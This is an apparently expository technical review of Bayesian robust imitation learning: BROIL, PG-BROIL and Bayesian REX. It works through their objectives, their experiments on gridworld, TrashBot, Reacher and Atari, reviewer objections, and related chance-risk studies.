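A linear program can maximise the average return directly, because both the return and the equations are linear in the counts. CVaR needs one more step, because the shortfall in its formula, max(0, σ − X), has a kink at zero. BROIL replaces the shortfall with a separate variable zᵢ for each candidate reward function Rᵢ, whose probability is pᵢ. The full program is:

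maximise lambda × Σᵢ pᵢ (Rᵢ · u) + (1 − lambda) × (σ − Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α)),

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − Rᵢ · u and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every candidate, together with the visit equations and u ≥ 0.

The solver chooses the visit counts u, the threshold σ and the shortfalls zᵢ at once. Each zᵢ must be at least as large as the real shortfall under its candidate. If λ is below 1, any excess lowers the objective, so in the best solution each zᵢ equals the real shortfall. The solver therefore finds the policy and its worst cases together, even though changing the policy can change which candidates are the worst.

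Brown and colleagues use two versions of this program. The absolute version measures the robot's return under each candidate, as written above. The baseline-regret version subtracts the demonstrator's return under the same candidate, estimated from the red and white cells on her path. A positive result means the robot does better than she did. At lambda = 1 the two versions give the same policy, because the demonstrator's average return is a constant.

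### What each method did on the grid

Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions with Bayesian IRL and set alpha to 0.95, so the CVaR was the average over the worst 100 samples. The discount factor was 0.95, and the inverse temperature, which represents confidence in the demonstrator's skill, was 10. At that inverse temperature, a demonstrator choosing between two moves whose returns differ by 0.1 picks the worse one about 27% of the time.

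"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" compares BROIL with two earlier methods. One of them, maximum entropy IRL, ignores risk and reproduces the demonstrator's feature totals while keeping the robot's choices as random as possible. With this method, the robot on the grid sometimes cut through red cells or moved away from the exit.

The other comparison was Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), the worst-case method of Syed and colleagues. It maximises the robot's advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weighting of the features. Its original form does not allow negative weights, so the engineer must know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. Brown and colleagues removed this requirement because they wanted the robot to learn the signs of the weights from the demonstration. Syed and colleagues had already described an equivalent option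 for when the signs are unknown.

This change matters on the grid. If white could be good or bad, the least favourable weighting penalises any difference from the demonstrator's white total, including a lower one. Suppose she crossed four white cells and the robot always starts two white cells from the exit. Ignoring discounting, a robot that walks straight out differs from her by two, so LPAL scores it worse than one that wanders for two more steps. The robot in the experiment avoided red but moved very randomly and did not always leave quickly. If the engineer had specified that both colours were costs, LPAL would not have penalised the robot for leaving early.

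| Method | Behaviour on the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | Moves randomly, sometimes through red and sometimes away from the exit |
| LPAL | Avoids red but often takes a long time to leave |
| BROIL, absolute return, lambda = 0 | Takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right |
| BROIL, baseline regret, lambda = 0 | Avoids red completely |
| BROIL, baseline regret, higher lambda | Becomes more willing to take shortcuts |
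| BROIL, lambda = 1 | Takes a shortcut through red cells |

Brown and colleagues scored each policy on this grid under all 2,000 sampled reward functions and sorted the results, rather than choosing a true reward function. Both versions of BROIL did much better than the two earlier methods, and the baseline-regret version was ahead on both average result and CVaR. One reviewer of *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* praised the decision to leave out a true reward, saying it kept the analysis fair.

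However, this scoring favors BROIL. Its linear program finds the best available combination of average and CVaR for a given set of samples, so no other method can beat it on both measures when scored on the same samples. The experiment shows that the earlier methods do much worse on these measures, but not that BROIL would do better under a demonstrator's real preferences. Brown and colleagues also built the grid "to clearly showcase the benefits of BROIL".

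### Why the most cautious setting still crossed red

Surprisingly, the robot walks over a red cell in the absolute version even at lambda = 0. This happens because some of the sampled reward functions give white a high cost and red a cost only slightly higher. Under those functions, a long detour over white cells is the worst thing the robot can do.

Suppose the robot starts in the top right and has two ways out. The shortcut crosses two white cells and one red cell, and the detour crosses four white cells. There are two candidate reward functions. The first has probability 0.8 and gives each white cell a cost of 6 and each red cell a cost of 8. The second gives each white cell a cost of 1 and each red cell a cost of 10. The demonstrator crossed four white cells. With alpha = 0.95 and only these two candidates, the CVaR is the worse of the two results.

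| Measure | Route | White 6, red 8 | White 1, red 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute return | Shortcut | −20 | −12 | −20 |
| Absolute return | Detour | −24 | −4 | −24 |
| Return minus demonstrator's | Shortcut | +4 | −8 | −8 |
| Return minus demonstrator's | Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut has the better worst-case absolute return, because both routes do badly when white cells carry a high penalty and the shortcut crosses fewer of them. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes this effect, because she crossed white cells too. The remaining risk is that red cells are much worse than white ones. Only the shortcut crosses red cells, so the baseline-regret robot takes the detour.

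The example also shows why the robot takes the shortcut again at a higher lambda. Compared with the demonstrator, the shortcut is better by 1.6 on average but worse by 8 in the worst case. The detour scores 0 on both measures, so the robot switches to the shortcut once lambda exceeds 5/6, about 0.83. On the real grid, too, the policy changes only at certain values of lambda, and Brown and colleagues show one example value for each distinct policy.

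The baseline can also lead the robot across red. If the demonstrator had started closer to the exit and crossed only two white cells, her return would be −12 or −2. The shortcut's worst result relative to hers would then be −10 and the detour's would be −12, so the robot would cross red. We can infer very little from her short walk about the return to expect from a reasonable trip starting at the top right, but the planner still uses it as the standard. This is another form of the reference-point problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered in Lavaland.

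The absolute version also depends on a scaling convention. Brown and colleagues scale every sampled reward function so that its weight vector has length 1. With two colours, this leaves only the signs of the weights and their ratio to learn. The candidates in the example follow the same rule, apart from rounding and a factor of ten. If one colour's weight is close to the maximum size, the other must be close to zero, so no candidate can give white a large penalty and red a penalty many times larger.

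Brown and colleagues justify the scaling by noting that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change its optimal policy. This is true for each candidate separately, but CVaR compares returns across candidates, so scaling them can change which path it favors. If the example included a candidate with rewards of −6 for white and −80 for red, the shortcut would return −92 and the detour −24, and the absolute version would take the detour. Its choice to cross red therefore depends partly on the scaling rule, not just on the demonstration.

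The better version depends on the task. The absolute version suits a task where a large total cost is harmful in itself, for example because it could drain a robot's battery. The baseline-regret version makes more sense when the demonstrator's performance is acceptable and the main concern is doing worse than she did.

### A check without demonstrations

BROIL can also plan from a prior alone. Brown and colleagues tested this on machine replacement, a standard problem in which a factory decides when to replace expensive parts. A machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the factory either replaces parts or does nothing. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing is low on average, but the chance of a very high cost grows as the machine ages.

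They drew 2,000 reward functions from these distributions and set alpha to 0.99, so the CVaR covered the worst 20. With no demonstrator as a baseline, they used the absolute version. At lambda = 1, the factory never replaced anything. At lambda = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Values in between improved CVaR a lot and lowered average return slightly.

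The word "sometimes" refers to the method's odd ability to reduce risk by choosing at random. Suppose a robot must cross one of two cells. One has a reward of −10 and the other has a reward of 0, and each is equally likely to be the bad one. If the robot always crosses the same cell, its CVaR at alpha = 0.95 is −10. If it tosses a coin, its expected return is −5 whichever cell is bad, so its CVaR is −5. Yet the chance of receiving −10 on any single crossing is still one half.

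This happens because BROIL averages over the robot's own random choices before it measures risk. The averaging makes sense for a factory with many machines, since replacing parts in half of them limits the total loss. It is much less useful for a robot that crosses an unfamiliar surface once.

### Speed, and what the planner has to know

Brown and colleagues solved the linear program for a 60 by 60 grid, which has 3,600 states, in an average of 119 seconds on a laptop. In their reply to reviewers, published by NeurIPS, they also report solving a machine-replacement problem with 5,000 states in 163 seconds. They cite an earlier CVaR method that took two hours on a grid of similar size. That method addresses a different problem, chance risk under a known reward function, so the difference in times does not show that BROIL is faster at the same task.

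These times also exclude producing the candidates, which requires solving at least 2,000 planning problems for 2,000 samples. This is quick on a small grid, but on a large one it could easily take longer than the linear program.

The planner also requires the environment's exact transition probabilities. These are the coefficients in the visit equations, so an error in them produces a plan for the wrong environment. Each pair of state and action needs its own variable, so the 60 by 60 grid with four moves requires 14,400 visit counts. A robot arm whose position varies continuously would require infinitely many. Javed and colleagues later replaced the linear program with a policy-gradient method that can handle continuous movement.

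### What the reviewers objected to

All four reviewers agreed that NeurIPS should accept the paper, but most wanted stronger tests. They called the experiments small or simple, and individual reviewers asked for larger planning problems, experiments with people, and trials in healthcare or deep reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues responded with the speed measurements, which address the concern about problem size but don't test whether the method works with a real person's demonstrations.

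Two reviewers asked what happens when the prior or posterior is wrong. The NeurIPS reply concedes that the method depends heavily on their quality, as it says all Bayesian methods do, and leaves the problem to later work. The objection is serious because the method is meant to provide caution, and, as in Lavaland, caution can't help if the true reward is missing from the candidates. The grid experiment scored policies on the same candidates that the planner used, so it could not have revealed that an important one was missing.

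Another reviewer asked how sampling errors affect the final policy. Brown and colleagues pointed to existing research on optimisation with random samples but did not measure the effect. The effect could be large at high values of alpha. In the machine-replacement task, the CVaR depended on only 20 of the 2,000 samples, so a different random draw could noticeably change the worst cases.

A more specific complaint was that, in the absolute version on the red and white grid, the robot's action differed from the demonstrator's in one cell she had visited. The reviewer suspected that the planner rated the two actions equally. Brown and colleagues instead attributed the difference to a fairly low inverse temperature, which meant that her move counted as an occasional mistake under some candidates. They said a higher value would make the robot match all her actions. The paper's appendix reports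 very similar results across a range of values, which suggests either that the range did not go high enough or that they considered this difference minor.

They also accepted that CVaR is not always the best measure of risk. BROIL can use other convex risk measures, but the planner would then have to solve a more general convex optimisation problem instead of a linear program. They answered the objection that real rewards are rarely linear in known features by saying that linear models are fast and usually need less data.

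One reviewer suggested learning a reward function in one environment and planning with it in another, where the method "should do quite well". Brown, Niekum and Petrik promised to add such an experiment. Their final paper includes the speed tests but no transfer experiment, and their released code lists none either. On the red and white grid, the robot plans on the same map that the demonstrator used, so the experiment tests how it behaves in cells she never visited but not on a new map.

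## The gray-zone tasks: from grid cells to continuous movement

BROIL's linear program works only on maps with a finite number of cells and known transition probabilities. For robots that move continuously and may slide or drift in ways nobody has modelled, Javed and colleagues replaced it with PG-BROIL (policy gradient BROIL), which learns by trial and error. PG-BROIL keeps BROIL's soft-robust objective, the weighted mix of average return and CVaR, but only requires that the robot can try out its policy, usually in a simulator.

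Several of their test tasks carry over the idea of the strange cell. The space where the robot moves contains a region whose reward the robot does not know, and it can go through the region or around it.

### One round of training

A policy gradient method stores the policy in adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, which are typically the weights of a small neural network. The robot practises, and training then shifts θ so that actions that turned out well become more probable. With a single reward function, it is clear which actions those are. PG-BROIL works with a list of candidate reward functions rᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, and an action can turn out well under some of them and badly under others. Each round of training has four steps:

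1. The robot runs its current policy several times, and the program records every state and action.
2. The program scores all the runs under each candidate. The average score under candidate i is vᵢ, an estimate of the policy's return if rᵢ is the true reward function.
3. The program finds the threshold σ\* that gives the CVaR. Plotted against σ, the expression inside the CVaR formula consists of straight lines that meet at the values vᵢ. Its maximum lies at one of these values, so the program can simply try each in turn.
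4. The program adjusts θ, with extra weight on the candidates for which vᵢ is at or below σ\*.

The size of the extra weight comes from differentiating the objective. Let ∇vᵢ be the change in θ that raises vᵢ fastest. The average part of the objective contributes λ Σᵢ pᵢ ∇vᵢ. In the CVaR part, a candidate matters only through its shortfall σ\* − vᵢ, and candidates above the threshold have none. Adding the two parts gives

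∇(objective) = Σᵢ pᵢ kᵢ ∇vᵢ,

where kᵢ = λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if vᵢ ≤ σ\*, and kᵢ = λ otherwise.

The program estimates ∇vᵢ from the recorded runs. For each action, it multiplies the gradient of the action's log-probability by Φᵢ, which measures how much better the action did under rᵢ than the policy usually does from that state. The log-probability is the same for every candidate, so each action ends up with a single weight:

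w = Σᵢ pᵢ kᵢ Φᵢ.

A positive w makes the action more probable and a negative w makes it less probable. With 20 equally likely candidates, alpha = 0.95 and lambda = 0.8, the worst candidate has k = 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8 and the others have k = 0.8, so the worst one receives 24% of the total weight instead of 5%. If an action does 1 better than usual under 19 candidates and 5 worse under the worst one, its plain average is +0.7, and ordinary training would make it more probable. With the extra weight, w = 0.76 − 1.2 = −0.44, so PG-BROIL makes it less probable.

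At lambda = 1, every kᵢ equals 1 and the method becomes ordinary training on the average reward function. At lambda = 0, only the candidates in the tail count. In the baseline-regret version, subtracting the demonstrator's return only changes which candidates fall in the tail, because her return does not depend on θ.

Scoring the same runs under many reward functions takes more computation but no additional runs, and collecting runs is often the most demanding part of this kind of learning. CVaR training for chance risk uses its data less efficiently. *Return Capping* (2025) explains that the usual gradient comes only from the worst runs, so a method concerned with the worst 5% learns nothing from the other 95%. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026), the gradient can also vanish, which researchers often overlook when they assume continuous rewards.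 In PG-BROIL, the tail consists of candidate reward functions instead of runs. It always contains at least one candidate, and every run provides information about that candidate.

### Three standard tasks with an unknown reward

For the first experiments, Javed and colleagues modified three tasks and wrote the candidate rewards and their probabilities themselves, so that errors in learning a reward could not affect the results.

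In CartPole, a cart moves along a track while balancing a pole. The modified reward is b times the cart's position, where the centre of the track is 0 and positions to the left are negative. b takes one of seven equally likely values, from −1 to 0.2 in steps of 0.2. Their average is −0.4, so the cart earns more on average by moving left, but it loses reward there if b is 0.2, whereas at the centre it earns 0 for any b.

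In the point-mass task, a robot modeled as a single point pushes itself in the compass directions towards a goal, against drag and small random disturbances. The map contains gray zones of uncertain cost, which Javed and colleagues compare to grass that is probably easy to cross but could hide mud or holes.

Reacher is a simulated two-link arm that must move its tip to a goal on a flat surface. Normally the arm loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal. The modified version adds a red circle. Inside it, the arm receives a bonus of 2 with probability 0.8, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.1, and no change with probability 0.1. The circle could represent a part of the table where the arm might break something.

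| Task and choice | Average reward per step | Reward in the worst cases | alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, one unit left of the centre | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Point mass, inside a gray zone | +5 | −500 | 0.96 |
| Reacher, inside the red circle | +1.4 | −2 | 0.9 |

The gray-zone and red-circle figures leave out the distance to the goal. In each task the risky choice has the better average, so a robot that ignores risk should take it.

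With only seven candidates, the CartPole task also exposes a flaw in the update formula. Each candidate has a probability of about 0.14, which is more than the whole 5% tail, so the CVaR is the return under the worst candidate. The formula should count that return once, but it divides 0.14 by 0.05 and counts it about 2.9 times. As a result, the formula favors moving left only when lambda exceeds about 0.59, instead of the 1/3 implied by the objective, and the robot is more cautious than its stated setting. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) gives the CVaR gradient as an average over the tail, which divides by the tail's actual probability and avoids this overcounting.

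### The gray zone in numbers

The extra reward in the gray zone has five possible values:

| Value | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average is −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = +5. The worst 10% of cases are half −500 and half −40, so they average −270. The worst 5% are all −500, so the worst 4%, which the robot with alpha = 0.96 looks at, also average −500.

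The small positive average is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from +50 to −500 lowers the average by 5.5, to −0.5, and a robot that ignores risk would no longer have a reason to seek out the zone. The worst-5% average would still be −500. Nobody could judge the probability of hidden mud to within one percentage point, so the average would be less reliable than the worst-5% average.

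The printed reward formula has a sign problem, so anyone who rebuilds the task from it alone would get a different task. Javed and colleagues write the reward as −(d² + b), where d is the distance to the goal and b is the value in the table. This subtracts b, so −500 becomes a bonus of 500 and the common values of +50 become the worst cases. In the text, they instead describe a zone that is favourable on average and occasionally terrible. The paths they report fit that description better, and the figures in this report follow it.

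### How the paths changed with lambda

At high values of lambda, the point-mass robot drove straight through the gray zone. At lambda = 0.45 it partly avoided the zone, and at low values it took a longer path that avoided it almost entirely. In CartPole, as in the point-mass task, lowering lambda reduced average return but improved CVaR. In Reacher, the arm entered the red circle in a smaller share of episodes as lambda fell.

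At lambda = 0.45 the robot still touched the zone, where each step changes the objective by 0.45 × 5 − 0.55 × 500, or about −273. Every step also subtracts the squared distance to the goal, which is 400 at a distance of 20, so cutting across a corner of the zone is worthwhile if one step inside it saves one step of travel at that distance. How cautious the robot looks on the map therefore depends on the map's scale as well as on lambda and alpha.

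On the point-mass task, the policy trained with lambda = 0 did worse than the one trained with lambda = 0.2 on both average return and CVaR. At lambda = 0 the objective is the CVaR, so the best policy for it has the highest possible CVaR. Training must have failed to find that policy, which can't happen with BROIL's linear program on a grid.

Javed and colleagues attribute the failure to an excessive focus on tail risk, and suspect the abrupt threshold in the update. A small change in the policy can move a candidate into or out of the tail and suddenly change its weight. They also tried the entropic risk measure,

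−(1/a) log E[exp(−aX)],

which gives every candidate a weight that rises smoothly as the policy's return under it gets worse. Here a sets how sensitive the measure is to bad results. The results were similar to those with CVaR, which suggests that the threshold is not the whole explanation. The paths did differ somewhat. At lambda = 0 and 0.2, the point-mass robot cut through the edge of the gray zone with the entropic measure, while with CVaR it stayed out.

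### Candidate rewards from preferences

The next experiments required a posterior learned from data. The repeated planning in Bayesian IRL is especially slow when the planner is itself a learning program. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, removed this step by learning from comparisons. Their method, Bayesian REX (short for Bayesian Reward Extrapolation), takes recorded runs and a person's judgements about which run in a pair is better. It assumes that

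P(the person prefers run j to run i) = exp(β R(j)) / (exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j))),

where R(i) is the total reward of run i under the candidate and β represents confidence in the judgements. If run j scores 2 more than run i and β = 1, the person prefers it with probability 0.88. The program only has to add up rewards along runs that already exist, so it never needs to know the best possible behaviour.

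For tasks with visual input, the method first trains a neural network to summarise each image as a short list of features. It then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Because the network is frozen, each run's feature totals stay fixed, and testing a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. With 66 preferences, one for each pair of 12 runs, a laptop produced 100,000 candidate rewards in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL took more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor to produce a single candidate.

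On random gridworlds, Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX when given more than five optimal demonstrations, but Bayesian REX did better when both methods received ranked demonstrations of lower quality. Bayesian REX also learned to play five Atari games without seeing the score, and exceeded the best demonstration in each. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, it averaged about 391 points when trained on the average reward, while the best demonstration scored 32.

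Brown and colleagues also used the posterior to look for policies that exploit a badly learned reward. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a player that does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game. This policy's real game score was 0, but it scored 102.5 under the average learned reward, compared with 57.6 for the best trained policy in the comparison. Value at risk at the 5% level, which accounts for possible bad results, reversed the ranking, with −1,557 for the do-nothing policy and 31.5 for the trained one.

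The same check gave a misleading warning in Breakout. A policy with a real score of 401 had a value at risk of −370, far below that of a policy that never released the ball. The demonstrations had never reached the upper bricks, so hitting them could still be bad under the posterior. Similarly, a cautious robot in Lavaland avoids the pot of gold because it is unfamiliar. Two more ranked runs, one from each policy, corrected both estimates, raising the good policy's value at risk to 289 and lowering the idle policy's to −13.5.

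### TrashBot: three comparisons and a misleading feature

TrashBot has the same controls as the point-mass robot but without the random disturbances. It moves in a white area with a gray border and should collect trash while staying off the gray. When it picks up a piece, a new one appears at a random place in the white area.

One of the researchers steered the robot by remote control to produce the demonstrations. The robot received three preferences, each comparing two demonstrations. The first showed that picking up trash is good, and the second showed that entering the gray area is bad. In the third, the robot collected more trash and spent less time in the gray area in the preferred demonstration.

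The robot's reward model was a weighted sum of three features: being in the gray area, being in the white area, and picking up a piece of trash. The white feature is misleading because the preferred runs tended to spend more time in the white area, though the researchers did not want the robot to be there for its own sake. Three preferences are too few to tell whether those runs were preferred for their time in the white area or for the other features.

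Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with five other methods:

- Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions.
- GAIL trains a policy until a second program can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrations.
- RAIL is a version of GAIL that also avoids unusually bad runs.
- Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) trains on the single reward function that best explains the preferences.
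- Bayesian REX trains on the average reward function in the posterior.

The first three can't use preferences, so they received only the better run from each pair. The table gives averages over 10 random seeds (repetitions of training with different random numbers), with 100 test episodes of 100 steps for each seed. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Pieces of trash | Steps in the gray area |
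|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| PBRL | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |

PG-BROIL collected more than twice as much trash as the next best method, a gap much larger than the spreads. This result used alpha = 0.95 and lambda = 0.8, the best of the lambda values tried.

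The comparison with Bayesian REX is the most useful because both methods infer the posterior in the same way. Bayesian REX trains on the average reward, which is equivalent to PG-BROIL with lambda = 1, so putting 20% of the weight on the worst cases raised the amount of trash collected from 1.6 pieces to 8.4.

The evidence that PG-BROIL avoids the gray area better is much weaker than the evidence that it collects more trash. In a separate comparison with GAIL, over 100 test episodes, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.04 steps in the gray area, about twenty times the figure in the main table, even though both comparisons used 200,000 training steps. GAIL with 82 times as much training spent only 0.35 steps in the gray area, but still collected just 3.3 pieces.

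### What the learned rewards explain

Javed and colleagues inspected the learned reward functions to find out why the other methods collected so little trash. PBRL's function put a large weight on trash and a small positive weight on the white area. They suspect that its robot settled for the easy reward of staying there. The average reward function used by Bayesian REX penalised the gray area but gave roughly equal weights to trash and white. Its robot roamed the whole white area, including the edges, and sometimes built up too much speed and slid into the gray. Behavioural cloning failed because it copied a demonstration in which the robot circled a piece of trash without picking it up.

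Both the training and the learned reward help explain PBRL's behaviour. If every position is either white or gray, a robot that stays in the white area for all 100 steps receives the same white bonus whether or not it collects trash there. The best policy under PBRL's learned reward would therefore stay in the white area and collect as much trash as possible. Javed and colleagues describe the policy PBRL actually learned as a local maximum, meaning that small changes don't improve it even though a much better policy exists. Better training might have improved PBRL's result with the same learned reward.

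Many of PG-BROIL's candidate reward functions had negative weights on the white area. Under those functions, a robot loses reward by waiting there, so a cautious robot can't treat waiting as safe. Javed and colleagues attribute PG-BROIL's success to this.

The white weight also influences which candidates count as the worst cases. Consider two reward functions that both fit the preferences:

| Candidate | White | Gray | Trash | Return for 100 white steps and 5 pieces |
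|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 52 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −7 |

B is the worst case for almost any reasonable behaviour because it penalises every white step, so PG-BROIL gives B extra weight. Trash also happens to be worth more under B, where one piece is worth as much as avoiding three steps into the gray area, compared with less than one step under A.

The real posterior had a similar pattern. For one seed, the correlation between the white and trash weights was −0.46, so functions with a low white weight tended to have a high trash weight. Part of this pattern comes from scaling, because the absolute values of the three weights had to sum to 1. Some of PG-BROIL's advantage may thus come from luck, because the functions with the lowest returns happened to have high trash weights, which matched the right goal. In a task where the lowest-return functions had low trash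 weights, emphasizing them would push the robot the wrong way.

The worst 5% also contained only one reward function, because Javed and colleagues ran the posterior sampler for 20,000 steps but kept only 20 functions. BROIL's worst 5% on the red and white grid contained 100. With only one, chance can easily determine which function the robot protects itself against, although the small spread over ten seeds suggests that this did little harm in TrashBot.

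They also found that alpha has to exceed 0.8 before lambda has much effect. At lower values of alpha, the tail includes so many candidates that its average is close to the overall average.

### An arm that meets an unfamiliar region

In the second Reacher experiment, a reward learned in one environment is used in another, as one reviewer of BROIL had requested. In the demonstrations, the arm never entered the red region, which was never near the goal. During training and testing, the goal appeared in random places, and the red region sometimes lay between the arm and the goal.

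The reward had two features, being at the target and being in the uncertain region. The robot received five preferences over six runs taken from checkpoints of another learning program. The ranking followed the true reward, so it contained none of the mistakes a real person would make. Every candidate in the posterior gave the target a strongly positive weight, but the weights for the uncertain region ranged from −1 to +1 because the runs contained no information about it.

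The averages below cover three seeds and 100 test episodes of 200 steps. PG-BROIL used alpha = 0.9 and lambda = 0.15.

| Method | Steps in the uncertain region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |
| RAIL | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| GAIL | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| Bayesian REX | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
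| PBRL | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |

GAIL and RAIL also stayed out of the region, but they hardly ever reached the target. Only PG-BROIL did both. Its lead over Bayesian REX at the target is small compared with the spreads, so the two differ mainly in the number of steps spent in the region, which was 13.5 for Bayesian REX and 1.7 for PG-BROIL.

Bayesian REX and PBRL entered the region because their reward functions gave it a positive weight. The demonstrations provide no reason for the weight to be positive. If the prior treats positive and negative weights alike, the average of a few samples could just as easily have been negative, and Bayesian REX would then have avoided the region too. PG-BROIL's behaviour depends much less on the sign of the average, because it responds to negative weights in the posterior even when the average is positive. This is an advantage in a new environment,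 but the experiment also gave the method a feature that marks the unfamiliar region, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had removed in the harder versions of Lavaland.

### Boxing

The last test used the Atari game Boxing, where the score is the number of hits an agent lands minus the number it takes. A program with little training produced the four demonstrations, and the game score determined the three preferences between them. The reward had three features: hitting the opponent, getting hit, and staying away.

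| Method | Game score |
|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 23.9 ± 13.5 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.7 ± 5.3 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 4.7 |
| RAIL | 0.5 ± 4.9 |
| GAIL | −0.2 ± 5.8 |
| PBRL | −15.0 ± 8.2 |

These are averages over three seeds and 100 test episodes. PG-BROIL's figure is again for the best lambda, here 0.3, with alpha = 0.9.

Both the most probable and the average reward function put a high weight on landing hits and neglected the penalty for getting hit. Agents trained on these functions stayed close to the opponent and were exposed to its punches. PG-BROIL also gave weight to candidate reward functions that penalised getting hit, so its agent tried both to land punches and to avoid the opponent's. PG-BROIL's lead is large, but so is the spread, and three seeds are too few to give a good estimate of how often training would go this well.

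The game is much more complex than a grid, but inferring its reward is not much harder. Two of the three features are the quantities that make up the score, so the agent only had to find the right signs and sizes for three weights. Javed and colleagues leave learning a robust policy from raw images to future work.

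## Risky terrain and lucky demonstrators: caution about chance

In the gray-zone tasks, the reward for a region was uncertain. In other tests, the reward is clear but events are uncertain. For example, the ground may give way or a motor may push too hard. This is chance risk, like the slippery surface in the yard example. It poses a particular problem for imitation because a demonstrator can take a risk and avoid harm by luck.

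### Slippery cells, traps and hidden obstacles

In *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Shahrooei and Baheri (2025) adapted three small navigation tasks to study risk that comes from chance. Their agent learns by trial and error from rewards, without a demonstrator.

| Task | Hazard | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 grid | Slippery cells give a random reward between −12 and 10 | −1 per ordinary move, −10 for hitting a wall |
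| 10 by 7 cliff walk | Trap cells force the agent down towards the cliff | −1 per move, 101 at the goal, −49 at the cliff |
| 10 by 10 rover map | Moves sometimes veer off course, and the rover detects an obstacle in a neighbouring cell with probability 0.6 | −2 per cell, −10 per collision, 0 at the goal |

If every value between −12 and 10 is equally likely, a slippery cell gives −1 on average, the same as an ordinary cell, but its worst 5% of outcomes average −11.45. An agent that only maximizes the average has no reason to avoid these cells, which makes them a good test of caution. The cliff walk is a less clear test. As described, a trap always forces the agent down, so an agent that had the map would face no risk from chance there. The danger comes from the random moves an agent makes while exploring.

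The agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after new experience. Shahrooei and Baheri give an action a high risk score U if it accounts for much of the mismatch between the old estimates and the new targets. The agent then prefers the action with the highest value minus β × U, where β sets its caution. In their example with β = 0.5, the action with the highest value, 0.4, has a risk score of 0.62 and drops to about 0.09. The agent instead chooses an action with a value of 0.3 and a risk score of 0.37, which drops only to about 0.11. An action the agent has hardly tried can also need large corrections, so early in training a high score can reflect inexperience as well as chance.

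On the slippery grid, the cautious agent's average return was −12.0, compared with −13.4 for Q-learning and −15.7 for SARSA, two standard learning algorithms. If slippery and ordinary cells have the same average reward, avoiding slippery cells doesn't by itself raise the average return, so this gain must come from better learning. The differences are also small relative to the standard deviations of 13 to 17.

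The cliff results are stronger. The cautious agent averaged 21.7 failures, compared with 61.5 for Q-learning and 72.7 for SARSA. These are reductions of 65% and 70%, although the paper's text gives 30% and 35%. The advantage mostly disappeared on the rover map. When obstacles were harder to detect, the cautious agent had slightly fewer collisions than the ordinary one but a lower return (−264 compared with −248).

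### Copying someone who was lucky

In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) built a four-state task in which the agent has to imitate a lucky demonstrator. From the starting state s0, a safe action leads to s1. A risky action can lead to s2, but with some probability it leads to s3, an absorbing state that the agent can't leave. The demonstrator, a simulated agent, took the risky action twice, reached s2 both times, and then took only safe actions.

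A general-utility MDP is a decision problem whose objective can be any function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Here the objective is to minimise

‖d − d_E‖²,

where d holds the agent's visit shares and d_E holds the demonstrator's. The shares are discounted visit counts, like those in BROIL, rescaled to sum to 1. The demonstrator has a share of zero in s3, so the objective penalises an agent that gets stuck there. It also penalises an agent that never visits s2, and the only way to reach s2 is to take the same risk.

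The published shares are precise enough to reconstruct the demonstrator's run. The demonstrator took the risky action on its first and third steps and stayed in s2 for one step each time. The task description gives a 10% chance per step of returning to s0, but the demonstrator returned on nine of its ten opportunities, so the 10% may be the chance of staying.

The table compares the demonstrator with two possible 20-step runs, assuming the safe agent returns from s1 after one step. It adds up the shares by state, whereas the real objective also distinguishes between actions.

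| State | Demonstrator | Agent that stays safe | Agent whose first risk fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, start | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| s1, safe | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0 |
| s2, lucky | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| s3, stuck | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Squared distance from demonstrator | 0 | 0.06 | 1.08 |

The demonstrator's shares add up to slightly more than 1 because its record has 21 steps, but the shares are calculated by dividing by 20.

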